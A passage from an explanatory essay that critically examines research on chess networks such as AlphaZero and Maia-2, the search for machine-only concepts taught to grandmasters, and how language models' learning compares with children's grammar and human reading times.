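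The example shows that a shared order of learning doesn't necessarily determine the final choice of moves. Since people also play both replies, it isn't evidence that an agent that learned in a human-like order ended up with concepts people lack.

### A concept can be readable without being used

Probes can recover a concept that hardly affects the value output, as they did with the imbalance score. The weights in the approximation of that output are better evidence that the network uses a concept, but they are also only correlations. King safety could get a high weight even if AlphaZero relied instead on some unfamiliar feature that usually accompanied it.

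An obvious remedy is to change the concept and see how the output changes. This is difficult in chess because concepts are interdependent. Suppose a White rook is attacking Black's queen, which stands between the rook and Black's king. Moving the queen out of the rook's reach removes the threat to the queen but puts the king in check, so McGrath and colleagues could not change one concept without changing the other. Altering the network's internal activity directly avoids this problem, but it may produce a pattern that never occurs in normal play, in which case the output may mean little.

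In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) did intervene directly on another chess network, Maia-2, which predicts the moves of human players at a specified rating. They found a large gap between what could be read from the network and what affected its moves. They selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicted a blunder when told that the player was weak and the best move when told that the player was strong. The board and the network's weights were the same in both cases.

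In these positions, Maia-2 predicted the best move 14.4% of the time for ratings below 1200 and 89.4% of the time for ratings from 1800 to 1999. But probes for 172 concepts were right about 96% of the time, with a difference of only about half a percentage point between ratings. The network still contained information about a threatened piece when it predicted a move that did not address the threat.

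Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's representation into move probabilities. Accuracy at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%, so most of the information needed to find good moves was already in the representation. Layers trained for one concept lost much of their advantage on positions involving others, which suggests that they relied on something specific to the concept rather than on other information about the board. In a separate test, strengthening internal features linked to the relevant concepts raised accuracy to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

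Maia-2 imitates both weak and strong players with one set of weights, so those weights must encode concepts that it needs for predicting strong players but doesn't use when predicting a weak player's mistake. AlphaZero was trained only to predict game results and match its own search, so its training was less likely to leave useful knowledge unused. The experiment therefore shows how large the gap between encoded and used knowledge can be, but it doesn't measure that gap in AlphaZero.

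Researchers can also test both whether a concept is readable from a network and whether the agent uses it. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) did this for an AlphaZero-type agent that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones. It combined probes of the network at 21 checkpoints with tests of the agent's moves on specially designed boards. The probes give the order in which concepts become readable, and the move tests give the order in which they affect play. A comparison with people should probably use the second order, because we usually judge what beginners have learned by what they do.

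### What the probes' errors might contain

An r² of 0.75 for Stockfish's evaluation is surprisingly high for a network that never saw Stockfish play, but it leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained. Some of that might reflect ideas about chess that Stockfish's formulas don't include, and much of it could come from the probe.

Suppose the network records a possible queen capture as activity on the queen's square. A sparse probe may give weight only to the squares where queens are most often captured, and would then miss some captures that the network recorded. Stockfish's overall threat score has a similar problem, because it combines the presence of threats with a judgement about how serious each one is. The network might detect the same threats as Stockfish but weigh them differently. Consistent with this, probes for specific threats, such as an immediate checkmate, did much better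 than the probe for the overall score.

McGrath and colleagues looked for a pattern in the worst 0.05% of the probe's predictions of Stockfish's total score, or about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position much more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. This was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint that they tried, so they had not searched for a striking example.

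The likely explanation is a difference in search. When a position arises in the middle of an exchange of pieces, Stockfish automatically searches further ahead, so its evaluation formula doesn't need to account for the next capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so it helps if the network itself can detect that a queen is about to be captured. The probe's errors therefore reflected a real property of the network.

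The large errors revealed an idea that every chess player has. The same method could in principle expose a concept that only the machine has, but somebody would have to recognise what the positions with large errors had in common. This is easy when the common feature is a hanging queen, but if no person had a concept of it, the errors would look like noise. We therefore can't tell from a low score, or from errors that seem random, whether the network has an unfamiliar concept or the probe is inadequate.

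Also, a concept shows up in a probe's errors only if it interferes with predicting a human concept. For example, the network might have a concept that helps it choose between two good moves but is unrelated to Stockfish's evaluation. The probe for Stockfish's evaluation could then reach an r² of 1, leaving no errors to indicate that concept. Because of this limit of studying the machine through human concepts, Schut and colleagues searched for concepts without human labels.

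### Why some concepts fade in the later layers

Most of the probes' scores rose over the first ten layers and then stayed level. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers, about half the network, choose between moves or compute something outside the researchers' list of concepts. Machine-only concepts would be easiest to overlook in these layers.

In well-trained networks, the scores for a few concepts (threats, imbalance and Stockfish's version of material) peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply in later ones. These concepts may be intermediate results that the network computes, uses to work out something closer to the choice of a move, and then discards. The information may instead remain in a form that a weighted sum can't recover, and the probes can't distinguish these two explanations.

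The material score that fades is Stockfish's, which includes adjustments that depend on the position. With a simpler count, in which a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, McGrath and colleagues found that the difference between the two sides became easier to read in deeper layers. So the fading applies to Stockfish's adjustments and doesn't mean that AlphaZero stops counting pieces. This fits the earlier suggestion that AlphaZero shares the basic concept with people but weighs it differently.

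Probe accuracy falls much more with depth in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. Probes recognised human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deep layers. Guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy fell with three kinds of probe, including a small neural network, which can recover some information that a weighted sum misses. A change in how the transformer encodes the concepts is therefore a less convincing explanation here.

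This transformer is a poor substitute for AlphaZero in other respects. It learned from Stockfish's evaluations, which rest partly on human ideas, instead of from self-play. The comparison is also between layers of one finished network, not between stages of training, so a concept that is readable in layer 3 but not in layer 15 has not been learned and then forgotten.

The same transformer did worse on positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns so that players can't rely on memorised openings. Accuracy reportedly fell by 10–20%, although the detailed scores for one of the three kinds of probe fell by only about 4 to 11 points. The test had 240 positions for six concepts, or about 40 for each. At an accuracy of 65%, that gives a standard error of roughly 7.5 points, so the result for any single concept is very uncertain. A drop might mean that the network had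 memorised familiar patterns, as its investigators concluded, but the probes may also work less well on unfamiliar positions.

Some concepts became harder to read from AlphaZero's network as training went on. Stockfish's material score became harder to recover from the later layers after about 100,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues found that, as the program became stronger, the network's representation of threats first grew more like Stockfish's and then less like it. Olah's curve would predict this pattern if it applied to single concepts, but a change in how the network stores information could also produce it. The reversal could not have been foreseen from the earlier checkpoints, because both concepts had been getting steadily easier to read until then.

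## Extracting chess concepts that people did not have

A search for machine-only concepts has to start from the network rather than a list of human ideas. McGrath and colleagues tried this alongside their probes. They split the network's activity into a small number of recurring patterns and looked at the positions where each one was active. Some patterns were easy to recognise, such as one for the squares the opponent's pieces can reach, but Press and Golubev note that most of the patterns in the later layers remain uninterpreted.

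Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for candidate concepts, without requiring anyone to recognise them. They then tested whether another network, and finally four of the world's best chess players, could learn the concepts from examples. The first version of the study is *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), and the journal PNAS published a revised version in 2025. Both versions use the same method but report some results differently.

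The researchers first checked that their method could recover concepts people already have. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post about the study on the chess site Lichess, these included types of piece, concepts from Stockfish, openings, and themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of positions for testing chess programs. They then searched for concepts without using labels.

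### Choosing the positions

The researchers began the search with two versions of AlphaZero, the finished network and a checkpoint after 512,000 training steps that was 75 Elo points weaker. (A footnote in the paper's 2023 version gives the expected score for this gap as 0.68, but the standard Elo formula gives 0.61.) From 1,308 games, they kept 3,974 positions in which the policy outputs of the two versions favored different moves.

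These positions should often involve what the network learned late in training, but disagreement is only a rough guide to new knowledge because a network's preference can also drift between two equally good moves. This may have happened with Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez.

### Finding a concept in the network

For each position, AlphaZero's tree search produces a chosen line, the sequence of moves it selects as best for both sides, and several rejected lines that it rated lower or explored less. Schut and colleagues ignored pairs of chosen and rejected lines with similar ratings and visit counts, because AlphaZero's choice between them might have been arbitrary.

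They represent a concept as a vector v, a list with one weight for each number in a layer of the network. As with a probe, the weighted sum of the layer's activity, v·z, is the concept's score in that position. The researchers look for the vector that solves this problem:

minimise Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜⱼ⁻ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ J

Here zₜ⁺ is the layer's activity after t moves of the chosen line, and zₜⱼ⁻ is its activity at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move j. T is the length of the line and J is the latest branching point, usually T − 5. The concept must score at least as high throughout the chosen line as in every rejected one. Minimising the total size of the weights makes the vector sparse, like the probes described earlier. Sparsity fits the definition of a concept as a unit without irrelevant information. If a plan works by preventing something, such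 as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

Taken literally, the formula allows a useless solution, a vector of zeros, which gives every position the same score. In practice, the chosen line presumably has to outscore the rejected lines by some margin. In an invented example, a layer has only three numbers and the margin is 1. The activity is (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line, and (2, 1, 4) and (3, 3, 1) in two rejected lines. The vector with the smallest total weight that meets the margin is (0, 0.5, 0), which gives the chosen line a score of 2.5 and the rejected lines 0.5 and 1.5. Only the second number has any weight, so the method attributes the choice to that number.

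The layer in AlphaZero's network has 16,384 numbers, and a single line of play presumably gives far fewer inequalities. Some vector will therefore almost always satisfy them, even if the choice had no single explanation. Using several rejected lines narrows the possibilities, but many candidate vectors will still reflect accidental features of one position.

A vector can also mix concepts. In the doctoral thesis *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025), which includes the chess study, Schut tested concept vectors on artificial images of coloured shapes. When red shapes were more often triangles, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became entangled, and redness appeared to matter more for recognising striped triangles. Chess ideas also occur together, and a plan may depend on several, but the search looks for one concept at a time. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this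 limit and that their method would miss any concept a weighted sum cannot represent.

### Teaching a weaker network

To discard accidental candidates, the researchers tested whether each concept could help another network play. They collected positions, called prototypes, in which the concept's score was higher throughout AlphaZero's chosen line than in a rejected one. They used an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero as the student, training it on some of the prototypes and testing it on the rest.

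Training reduced the quantity

Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

where the sum runs over the training prototypes x, and π is a network's probabilities for the next move. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. On the test prototypes, the researchers counted how often the student's favourite move was the same as the teacher's.

After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student could match the finished network's choices as often as a checkpoint with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. The student had not seen the test positions, so it could not have memorised the answers.

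A student might improve just because its teacher is stronger. To check this, Schut and colleagues trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved much less than the ones trained on prototypes. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions. So the prototypes may have been better teaching material in general, perhaps because they were harder, and the extra improvement need not have come from one specific concept.

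For each concept, the student was the latest checkpoint that agreed with the finished network on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The 2025 version attributes the removal of 97.6% of the candidate concepts to this rule. Many of them may therefore have been removed because no checkpoint qualified as a student, rather than because a student failed to learn them.

Passing this test also does little to show that a concept is new to people. The published learning curves are for a student trained for 16,000 steps. In the runs that McGrath and colleagues studied, material had only just begun to affect the network's evaluations noticeably at about that stage, and king safety still had little weight. Such a student could lack a concept that any club player knows.

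### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

To find out whether AlphaZero's games contained anything that human games did not, Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from each and ran them all through AlphaZero's network. For each layer they calculated the rank, which is the number of independent directions in which the activity varies. If one number in a layer is always twice another, for example, the two together add only one direction. They treat rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts.

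| Part of the network | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, the last layer of the main part of the network, AlphaZero's games had 412 more directions than human games, a difference of about 5%. The researchers took this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack, and searched for new concepts in layer 19 and in layer 23, which feeds the choice of move. They rejected the explanation that AlphaZero's games contain more varied positions, because at the input those games had slightly fewer directions than human games.

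The comparison is weaker evidence about human knowledge than it seems, because AlphaZero's network processes both sets of games. A concept that the network has and no person has can be active in a position from a human game, even if neither player noticed it. Conversely, an idea that guided a grandmaster's play won't add to the rank if the network doesn't represent it. The rank for human games therefore measures how much of AlphaZero's own representation is useful for describing positions that people reach.

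Two sets of games can also have the same rank at the input but contain different positions. For example, suppose the input has two yes-or-no features, A and B, and a network computes a third number, which is 1 only if both are present. One set of games contains positions with neither feature, with A alone and with B alone. Another set also contains positions with both. The input has rank 2 in each set, but the network's activity has rank 2 in the first and rank 3 in the second. Both sets contain the same features, and the extra direction appears because A and B occur together in the second.

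The higher rank of AlphaZero's games might also come from the network, which trained on positions like these and so may distinguish them more finely than positions from human play. Running both sets of games through a network trained only on human games would help test this explanation. If AlphaZero's games still had the higher rank, the difference would more likely lie in the games themselves. Splitting the human games into two random halves would show how much the rank varies by chance.

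The final filter depends on the same comparison. For each set of games, the researchers used singular value decomposition, introduced earlier with Saxe's model, to find the main directions of the network's activity. They then rebuilt each concept vector as closely as possible from the first k directions and calculated

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

where each error is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. They kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the teaching test and about 17 would survive both filters.

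The researchers extracted these vectors from AlphaZero's games, so we would expect AlphaZero's games to rebuild them better even if the concepts were familiar. It would help to know how many established human concepts, extracted from AlphaZero's games in the same way, would pass this filter. If most did, passing it would be poor evidence that a concept is new.

### What searching late in training assumes

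Schut and colleagues safeguard novelty in two ways. They filter concepts using human games, and they choose positions where a late checkpoint disagrees with the finished network. The second method assumes that the concepts AlphaZero learns last are the most likely to be new to people.

The improvement after 512,000 steps is a reasonable place to look for concepts that people did not have. It probably owed little to learning the familiar ideas in Stockfish's evaluation, because the probe for Stockfish's total evaluation levelled off after about 128,000 steps. But a network can also gain 75 Elo points by weighing familiar ideas more accurately or by making fewer mistakes in complicated positions.

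The study covered only late concepts, so it can't show that they are more likely than early ones to be new to people. To test this, a researcher would need to repeat the whole procedure on pairs of earlier versions, such as the checkpoints after 32,000 and 64,000 steps, and compare what share of concepts passed the novelty filter. The time at which AlphaZero learned a concept would help to predict whether people have it if, say, 70% of late concepts and 20% of early ones passed, but not if about 70% of both did. Grandmasters could also try puzzles from both periods without knowing which one each puzzle came from.

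Even a positive result would compare concepts within one agent, not agents that learned in different orders.

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

One puzzle shows the kind of idea that survived the filters. In an ordinary-looking position, a grandmaster playing White chose 9.Be3, which brings the bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero preferred 9.Bg5, which lets Black attack the bishop by moving a pawn to h6. After 9...h6, the bishop retreats to e3, where the grandmaster's move would have put it directly.

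White seems to have gained nothing, but Black's pawn now stands on h6 instead of h7. This matters several moves later, in a line that AlphaZero calculated.

After the bishop's retreat, Black castles, the players exchange knights in the centre, and on move 12 White's queen captures a pawn there. Black moves the other knight so that a bishop behind it attacks the queen. White gives up the queen and takes the knight and then the bishop, which by the usual values is 9 points for 6, not counting the pawn captured earlier. White stands better because Black's pawn is on h6, which leaves the king behind it vulnerable, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

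The Lichess post gives a second reason for 9.Bg5. After the immediate 9.Be3, Black can exchange knights and prepare to advance the f-pawn to f5, with a good position. This advance is less effective when Black has a pawn on h6.

Each part of the plan is familiar. Strong players often provoke a pawn move that weakens a king's position, and they sometimes sacrifice a queen for long-term advantages. But it is unusual to foresee that such a small weakness will justify such a large sacrifice, and to spend a move provoking that weakness.

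In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to d2. In one continuation, White later advances and sacrifices the pawn on b4, even though White's king is behind it on b1. The grandmaster called this advance "not natural". White again gives up material and ignores a rule of thumb, this time about king safety.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept shared by the two puzzles as using tactical opportunities and the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic aims, often by improving the placement of the pieces. This description would fit a great deal of good chess, and they concede that it may not capture the concept and that what the puzzles have in common is not immediately clear.

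They also used a graph to look for connections between this concept and ones with human names. Its links reflected how strongly two concepts were related and how often they occurred together. The graph linked the concept to White's space and to recapturing pieces. Those links fit the two puzzles but don't explain how AlphaZero's concept differs from any other plan that gains space and wins back material.

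The researchers respond that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like old ones, because the available words refer to familiar ideas. A really new concept may need a new word. This is a fair point, but it makes the claim of novelty hard to check, because a reader who sees only familiar ideas in the description can't tell whether the words are inadequate or the concept is familiar.

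### Teaching four grandmasters

The human study used the same basic design as the test with networks. According to the Lichess post, the participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held some kind of world championship title. Schut and colleagues kept the individual results anonymous.

1. Each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
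2. They studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. They tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers split the puzzles between the first and last phases at random. They didn't tell the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept and gave no explanations in words. Each player worked on different concepts, 13 in all. According to the 2023 version, an answer with the right move but the wrong reasoning counted as incorrect.

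| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The counts come from the 2025 version; the 2023 version gives only percentages. The two versions differ slightly on the fourth grandmaster's final score. The 2025 version gives 7 of 15, or 47%, but lists an improvement of 6 percentage points, which fits the 2023 figure of 44%, or 7 of 16. If that score is out of 15, the final total would be 24 of 51.

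All four players improved, but they solved only 11 more puzzles in total, and the first grandmaster accounts for five of those. If we treat every puzzle as an independent trial, the gain of 21 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 39 points. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the results come from only four people and 13 concepts and so aren't independent.

The results for individual concepts are also mixed. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the result highly significant. But an error that small is inconsistent with their counts. Even if the changes were as similar as these counts allow, the ordinary standard error over 13 concepts would be about 0.32, so the average gain would be at most 2.7 standard errors.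 That would be suggestive but much weaker evidence.

In the 2025 version, Schut and colleagues ask readers to treat the study only as a proof of concept, and they call the human study preliminary in an abstract on their Oxford research group's website.

### What the grandmasters may have learned

The study had no control group, so we don't know how much the players would have improved without learning the concepts. They might have become used to the format, or the second set of puzzles might have been easier by chance. They might also have learned only that the natural-looking move was usually wrong. A player who followed that rule in the third phase would look harder for quiet moves and surprising sacrifices, and would find AlphaZero's move more often.

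Schut and colleagues discuss this last possibility, known as priming. They reply that world-class players already search for moves that aren't obvious, so they are probably less susceptible to it than weaker players. That may be true, but they did not test it. They could have shown some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, as they did with the student networks, or taught a player one concept and tested another. Any improvement on the unstudied concept would have to come from something more general.

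An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero rather than playing strength. AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, so its choice will usually be good. But a player could have lost a point for choosing an equally good move, unless the puzzles were selected to exclude positions with more than one. Two runs of AlphaZero would sometimes choose different moves, as they would for Black's reply in the Ruy Lopez, and each choice would be scored as wrong against the other. Researchers could use a later engine to check whether the grandmasters' moves became better or only more like AlphaZero's. Outsiders can't do this because the individual answers have not been released, for privacy reasons.

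The Lichess post raises a different doubt, that a grandmaster may know a concept but miss a critical move in the calculation. In the 9.Bg5 puzzle, for example, a player might understand that a pawn on h6 weakens the king and still not see the queen sacrifice on move 13. AlphaZero would then have an advantage in calculation rather than a concept that the grandmaster lacks. One grandmaster's comment that another idea was "hard to spot" is compatible with this.

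Schut and colleagues discuss several confounders in the 2025 version, such as differences in difficulty, overthinking and priming, but not this one. They do offer another explanation for why people miss AlphaZero's moves. People develop strong expectations about which concepts matter in which kinds of position, so they may not consider a queen sacrifice in a position that seems to call for ordinary development. AlphaZero formed its own associations and switches more easily between plans or sides of the board. On this account, the grandmaster has all the relevant concepts but doesn't combine them.

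A simple experiment could separate these explanations by showing grandmasters the position at the end of the line, after White has given up the queen, and asking who stands better. If they correctly choose White, they can evaluate the position and only didn't calculate that far or didn't think to look. If they choose Black, they judge such positions differently from AlphaZero, and calculating the moves more accurately would not have helped. The researchers suggest letting players explore each puzzle interactively, with AlphaZero replying to their moves, which would provide similar information.

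Showing that a concept is new is also in tension with showing that people can learn it. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching, and they improved after seeing only four worked examples of each concept. Ideas people pick up this quickly are probably close to ones they already have, as with the new moves that Go professionals adopted. If AlphaZero has concepts far from human ones, they would have been more likely to appear in this study as failures to learn.

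### Stating an engine's reasons as motifs

Schut and colleagues took concepts from inside the network but couldn't state them precisely. Press and Golubev instead asked language models to write down reusable ideas, or motifs, that explain why one line of play is better than another. They did not look inside the chess engine.

Their method, BinProp, begins with 200,000 chess positions, half of them winning for the player to move and half losing, according to the engine. A language model proposes a motif as a short program that returns yes or no for any position. The method keeps the motif if its frequency in winning positions exceeds its frequency in losing ones by more than one percentage point. For instance, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. If a new motif largely repeats an old one, the method keeps only the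 more informative one. After 100 rounds, the model uses the collected motifs to explain particular moves, favouring those that separate winning from losing positions in general and also fit the lines that follow the move.

Press and Golubev then tested the explanations on 24 unseen positions for each choice of move. A motif's score was its lowest accuracy on three groups of positions. All eight language models did better with BinProp than when asked directly for an explanation. The best result came from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose score rose from 0.031 to 0.296.

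This is a large improvement, but 0.296 is still a low score. A rule that answered at random for each position would be right about half the time in each group of eight, and the lowest of three such results averages about 0.35. Real motifs can score below this because they tend to give the same answer in similar positions. A motif that is true in all the good positions and in all the closely related bad ones scores zero. The test therefore shows that BinProp finds more general ideas than direct prompting does, but not that it usually finds the idea that decides between two moves.

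The collections contained better explanations than the ones the method usually chose. The average score rose to 0.660 when Press and Golubev used the correct answers to pick the best motif from the ones that all eight models had selected. Many differences between an engine's preferred line and a worse one therefore have a short description that applies to other positions, even if nobody yet knows how to choose it in advance.

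Fifteen chess masters, all with titles below grandmaster, compared the two kinds of explanation without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%), and in 74.6% (48.4% to 94.7%) on questions where all the masters who answered agreed. Both intervals include 50%, so the preference could be due to chance. Explanations with higher scores did slightly better, and masters chose them 77.5% of the time (52.9% to 95.2%) on the unanimous questions.

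Many of the motifs were familiar, such as having more material or keeping both bishops. Others were less usual. One model counted material only in a central block of squares and required a lead of two points there. Another compared the share of each player's legal moves that risked losing the moved piece. Both rules are built from ordinary parts and a person could understand either in a few seconds, but probably nobody teaches chess this way.

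Press and Golubev state that their test doesn't measure whether a motif matches the engine's internal reasoning. The motifs also come from language models trained on human writing, so the method is likely to favour ideas close to human ones. Researchers could still use it to study the concepts from AlphaZero, by running it on the published puzzles for one concept and looking for a motif that holds in AlphaZero's chosen lines but not in the rejected ones. A short motif that also worked on new puzzles for the same concept would describe what the puzzles have in common.

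### New parts, new combinations or new weights

Researchers use "machine-only concept" for three different things. The approximation of AlphaZero's value output from earlier can be extended to separate them:

value ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₁₂c₁c₂ + w₃c₃ + b)

Here c₁ and c₂ are scores on two human concepts. An agent with new weights has unusual values of w₁ or w₂, so it gives a familiar concept more or less weight than people do. An agent with a new combination uses the term w₁₂c₁c₂, which matters only when two familiar concepts occur together. An agent with a new part has a score c₃ that people don't use and can't work out from the concepts they have.

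The 9.Bg5 position is best described as a new combination. Suppose, with invented values, that a Black pawn on h6 is worth 0.3 pawns to White and that giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop lowers White's evaluation by 2. The total is −1.7 with the pawn on h6 and −2 with it on h7, so White would be losing in both cases. Changing these weights could put White ahead with the pawn on h6 only if that pawn counted as a severe weakness in every position, or if the sacrifice lost so little that it would also work with the pawn on h7. But if the weakness and the sacrifice together are worth an extra 2.5, White is 0.8 ahead with the pawn on h6 and still 2 behind with it on h7.

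New weights probably also play a part. Schut and colleagues mention a reduced emphasis on material, which would fit because both puzzles for this concept involve sacrifices. An agent that is more willing to give up material will consider more of these combinations and find the ones that work.

The evidence for new parts is much weaker. It consists of the difference in rank and the novelty filter, and either could result from familiar features occurring together more often in AlphaZero's games. A chess player can already name the ideas in the puzzles that the researchers explain in detail. The researchers also observe that the discovered concepts often combine known ideas in ways that go against human principles.

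Schut and colleagues decided in advance to count such new connections as machine-only knowledge, and Schut does the same in the thesis. The choice is defensible because a player who knows the connection will win games that another player loses. But grandmasters also find new connections, sometimes in a single tournament game, and we don't usually say they have concepts nobody else can have. By this definition, a strong human player and AlphaZero may differ mainly in how many connections they know and how quickly they find them.

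Researchers could test for new parts more directly by trying to predict an extracted concept's score from a weighted sum of known human concepts, then adding products of two or three of those concepts. If the weighted sum was enough, the extracted concept would differ only in how it weights human concepts. If the products were needed, the difference would be in how it combines them. Anything still unpredictable might reflect a new part, or just a human concept missing from the list.

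These distinctions affect what we can predict from AlphaZero's human-like start. If a new combination counts as a concept, the study gives fairly good evidence that an agent can learn simple ideas in a human-like order and still end with concepts that people lacked. If only new parts count, it does not yet give a clear example of this. Agents with the same parts can still combine them differently, and even 20 concepts can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Knowing the order in which an agent learned the 20 concepts isn't enough to predict which combinations it will find useful.

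## Language and vision networks compared with people as they train

Game studies have few agents to compare, and the published runs of AlphaZero differ only in their seeds. Researchers who study language and vision can score dozens of networks, or hundreds of checkpoints, against the same human data, such as the time people spend on each word of a story. They can then check whether a network that resembles people partway through training still does at the end.

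The language models learn to predict the next word in text that people wrote, and the vision networks learn mostly from photographs that people took and labelled. We should therefore expect them to end up more like people than AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself. If they still become less like people as they train, a lack of human data can't be the reason.

### Grammar in children and language models

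Children usually produce simple sentences ("The boy sang") before questions ("What sound does a cow make?"), and questions before sentences with relative clauses ("The boy that I saw sang"). In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) tested whether language models learn in the same order. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on Wikipedia text, each with a different random seed, and tested every copy every 100 training steps.

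The 96 tests consisted of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A copy got a pair right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. All the copies ended above chance on 64 of the tests. Evanson and colleagues recorded when each copy reached 90% of its final accuracy on each skill. The copies learned the skills in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.74.

The human data came from an earlier study of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to almost six years. The study counted a structure as learned if the child used it in a recorded sample of speech. Only three of the children's skills closely matched a test for the models: simple sentences, questions and relative clauses. These three skills appeared in the same order as in the children in 46 of the 48 copies, compared with about eight expected by chance.

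The two sets of tests measured different things. The children produced sentences in Hebrew, while the models chose between English verb forms. Simple sentences are also more common than relative clauses, so frequency alone might explain the order, much as Saxe's linear network learns stronger regularities first. The order also depends on when a skill counts as learned. The comparison with children counted a skill as learned once accuracy passed 55%. By the 90% rule, the copies learned one test of verbs in simple sentences among the last, and one with long-distance questions among the first.

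The copies also did not fully learn the children's grammar. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose the right verb by matching it to the nearest noun, because "cat" and "lady" are both singular. This shortcut fails when the two nouns differ in number, and on such sentences with relative clauses, the hardest type, the copies never did better than chance. They had learned in the children's order but relied on a shortcut where people use a rule. A larger GPT-2 model, trained on 40 gigabytes of text instead of 181 megabytes, was right more than 75% of the time on these sentences. Its size and extra data probably explain the better result, but Evanson and colleagues had only the finished model, so we don't know whether it learned in the same order.

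### Reading times and the two-billion-token peak

People read predictable words faster. To compare their expectations with a language model's, researchers calculate each word's surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. If the model's predictions resemble those of readers, readers should spend longer on words with high surprisal.

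Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, followed eight Pythia models through training. The models had between 70 million and 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order. One human dataset recorded 181 people pressing a key to reveal each word of ten stories, and another recorded the eye movements of ten people reading newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler first predicted reading times from simple facts such as word length, then measured how much adding surprisal improved the predictions.

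For most of the models, the improvement was greatest after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, which was only 0.7% of the way through training. At that point, larger models did not fit consistently better or worse than smaller ones. The fit then declined, and by the end of training, the larger the model, the worse it fit.

Networks can also be too small to develop human-like expectations. When Oh and Schuler trained eight smaller models, the fit of the smallest ones peaked later and levelled off, ending worse than that of slightly larger models. Across all sizes, fit followed a single curve as next-word prediction accuracy increased, rising up to a point and then falling.

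Later work has confirmed the decline. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) found that it also occurred in models whose training text excluded the test stories. It was therefore not caused by models having seen the stories during training, which would have made their predictions unnaturally good. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extended the finding from reading times to brain scans.

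But the decline depends on what people are reading. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models of different sizes on 30 billion tokens and compared 40 checkpoints of each with three eye-movement datasets. The table gives the improvement in predicting total reading time, averaged over the later part of training. The scores depend on how much data each dataset contains, so they can only be compared within a row.

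| Reading material | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion | Peak for the largest model | Its loss of fit from peak to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 | 13.5 billion tokens | 3% |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 | 2.5 billion tokens | 24% |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 | 0.2 billion tokens | 85% |

For the novel, larger models fit better and hardly declined with further training. For the encyclopedia-style passages, the largest model's final score was less than a third of the smallest model's. The networks were the same for both texts, so whether the largest model counts as the most or the least human-like depends on the text.

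### Vision networks and a visual brain area

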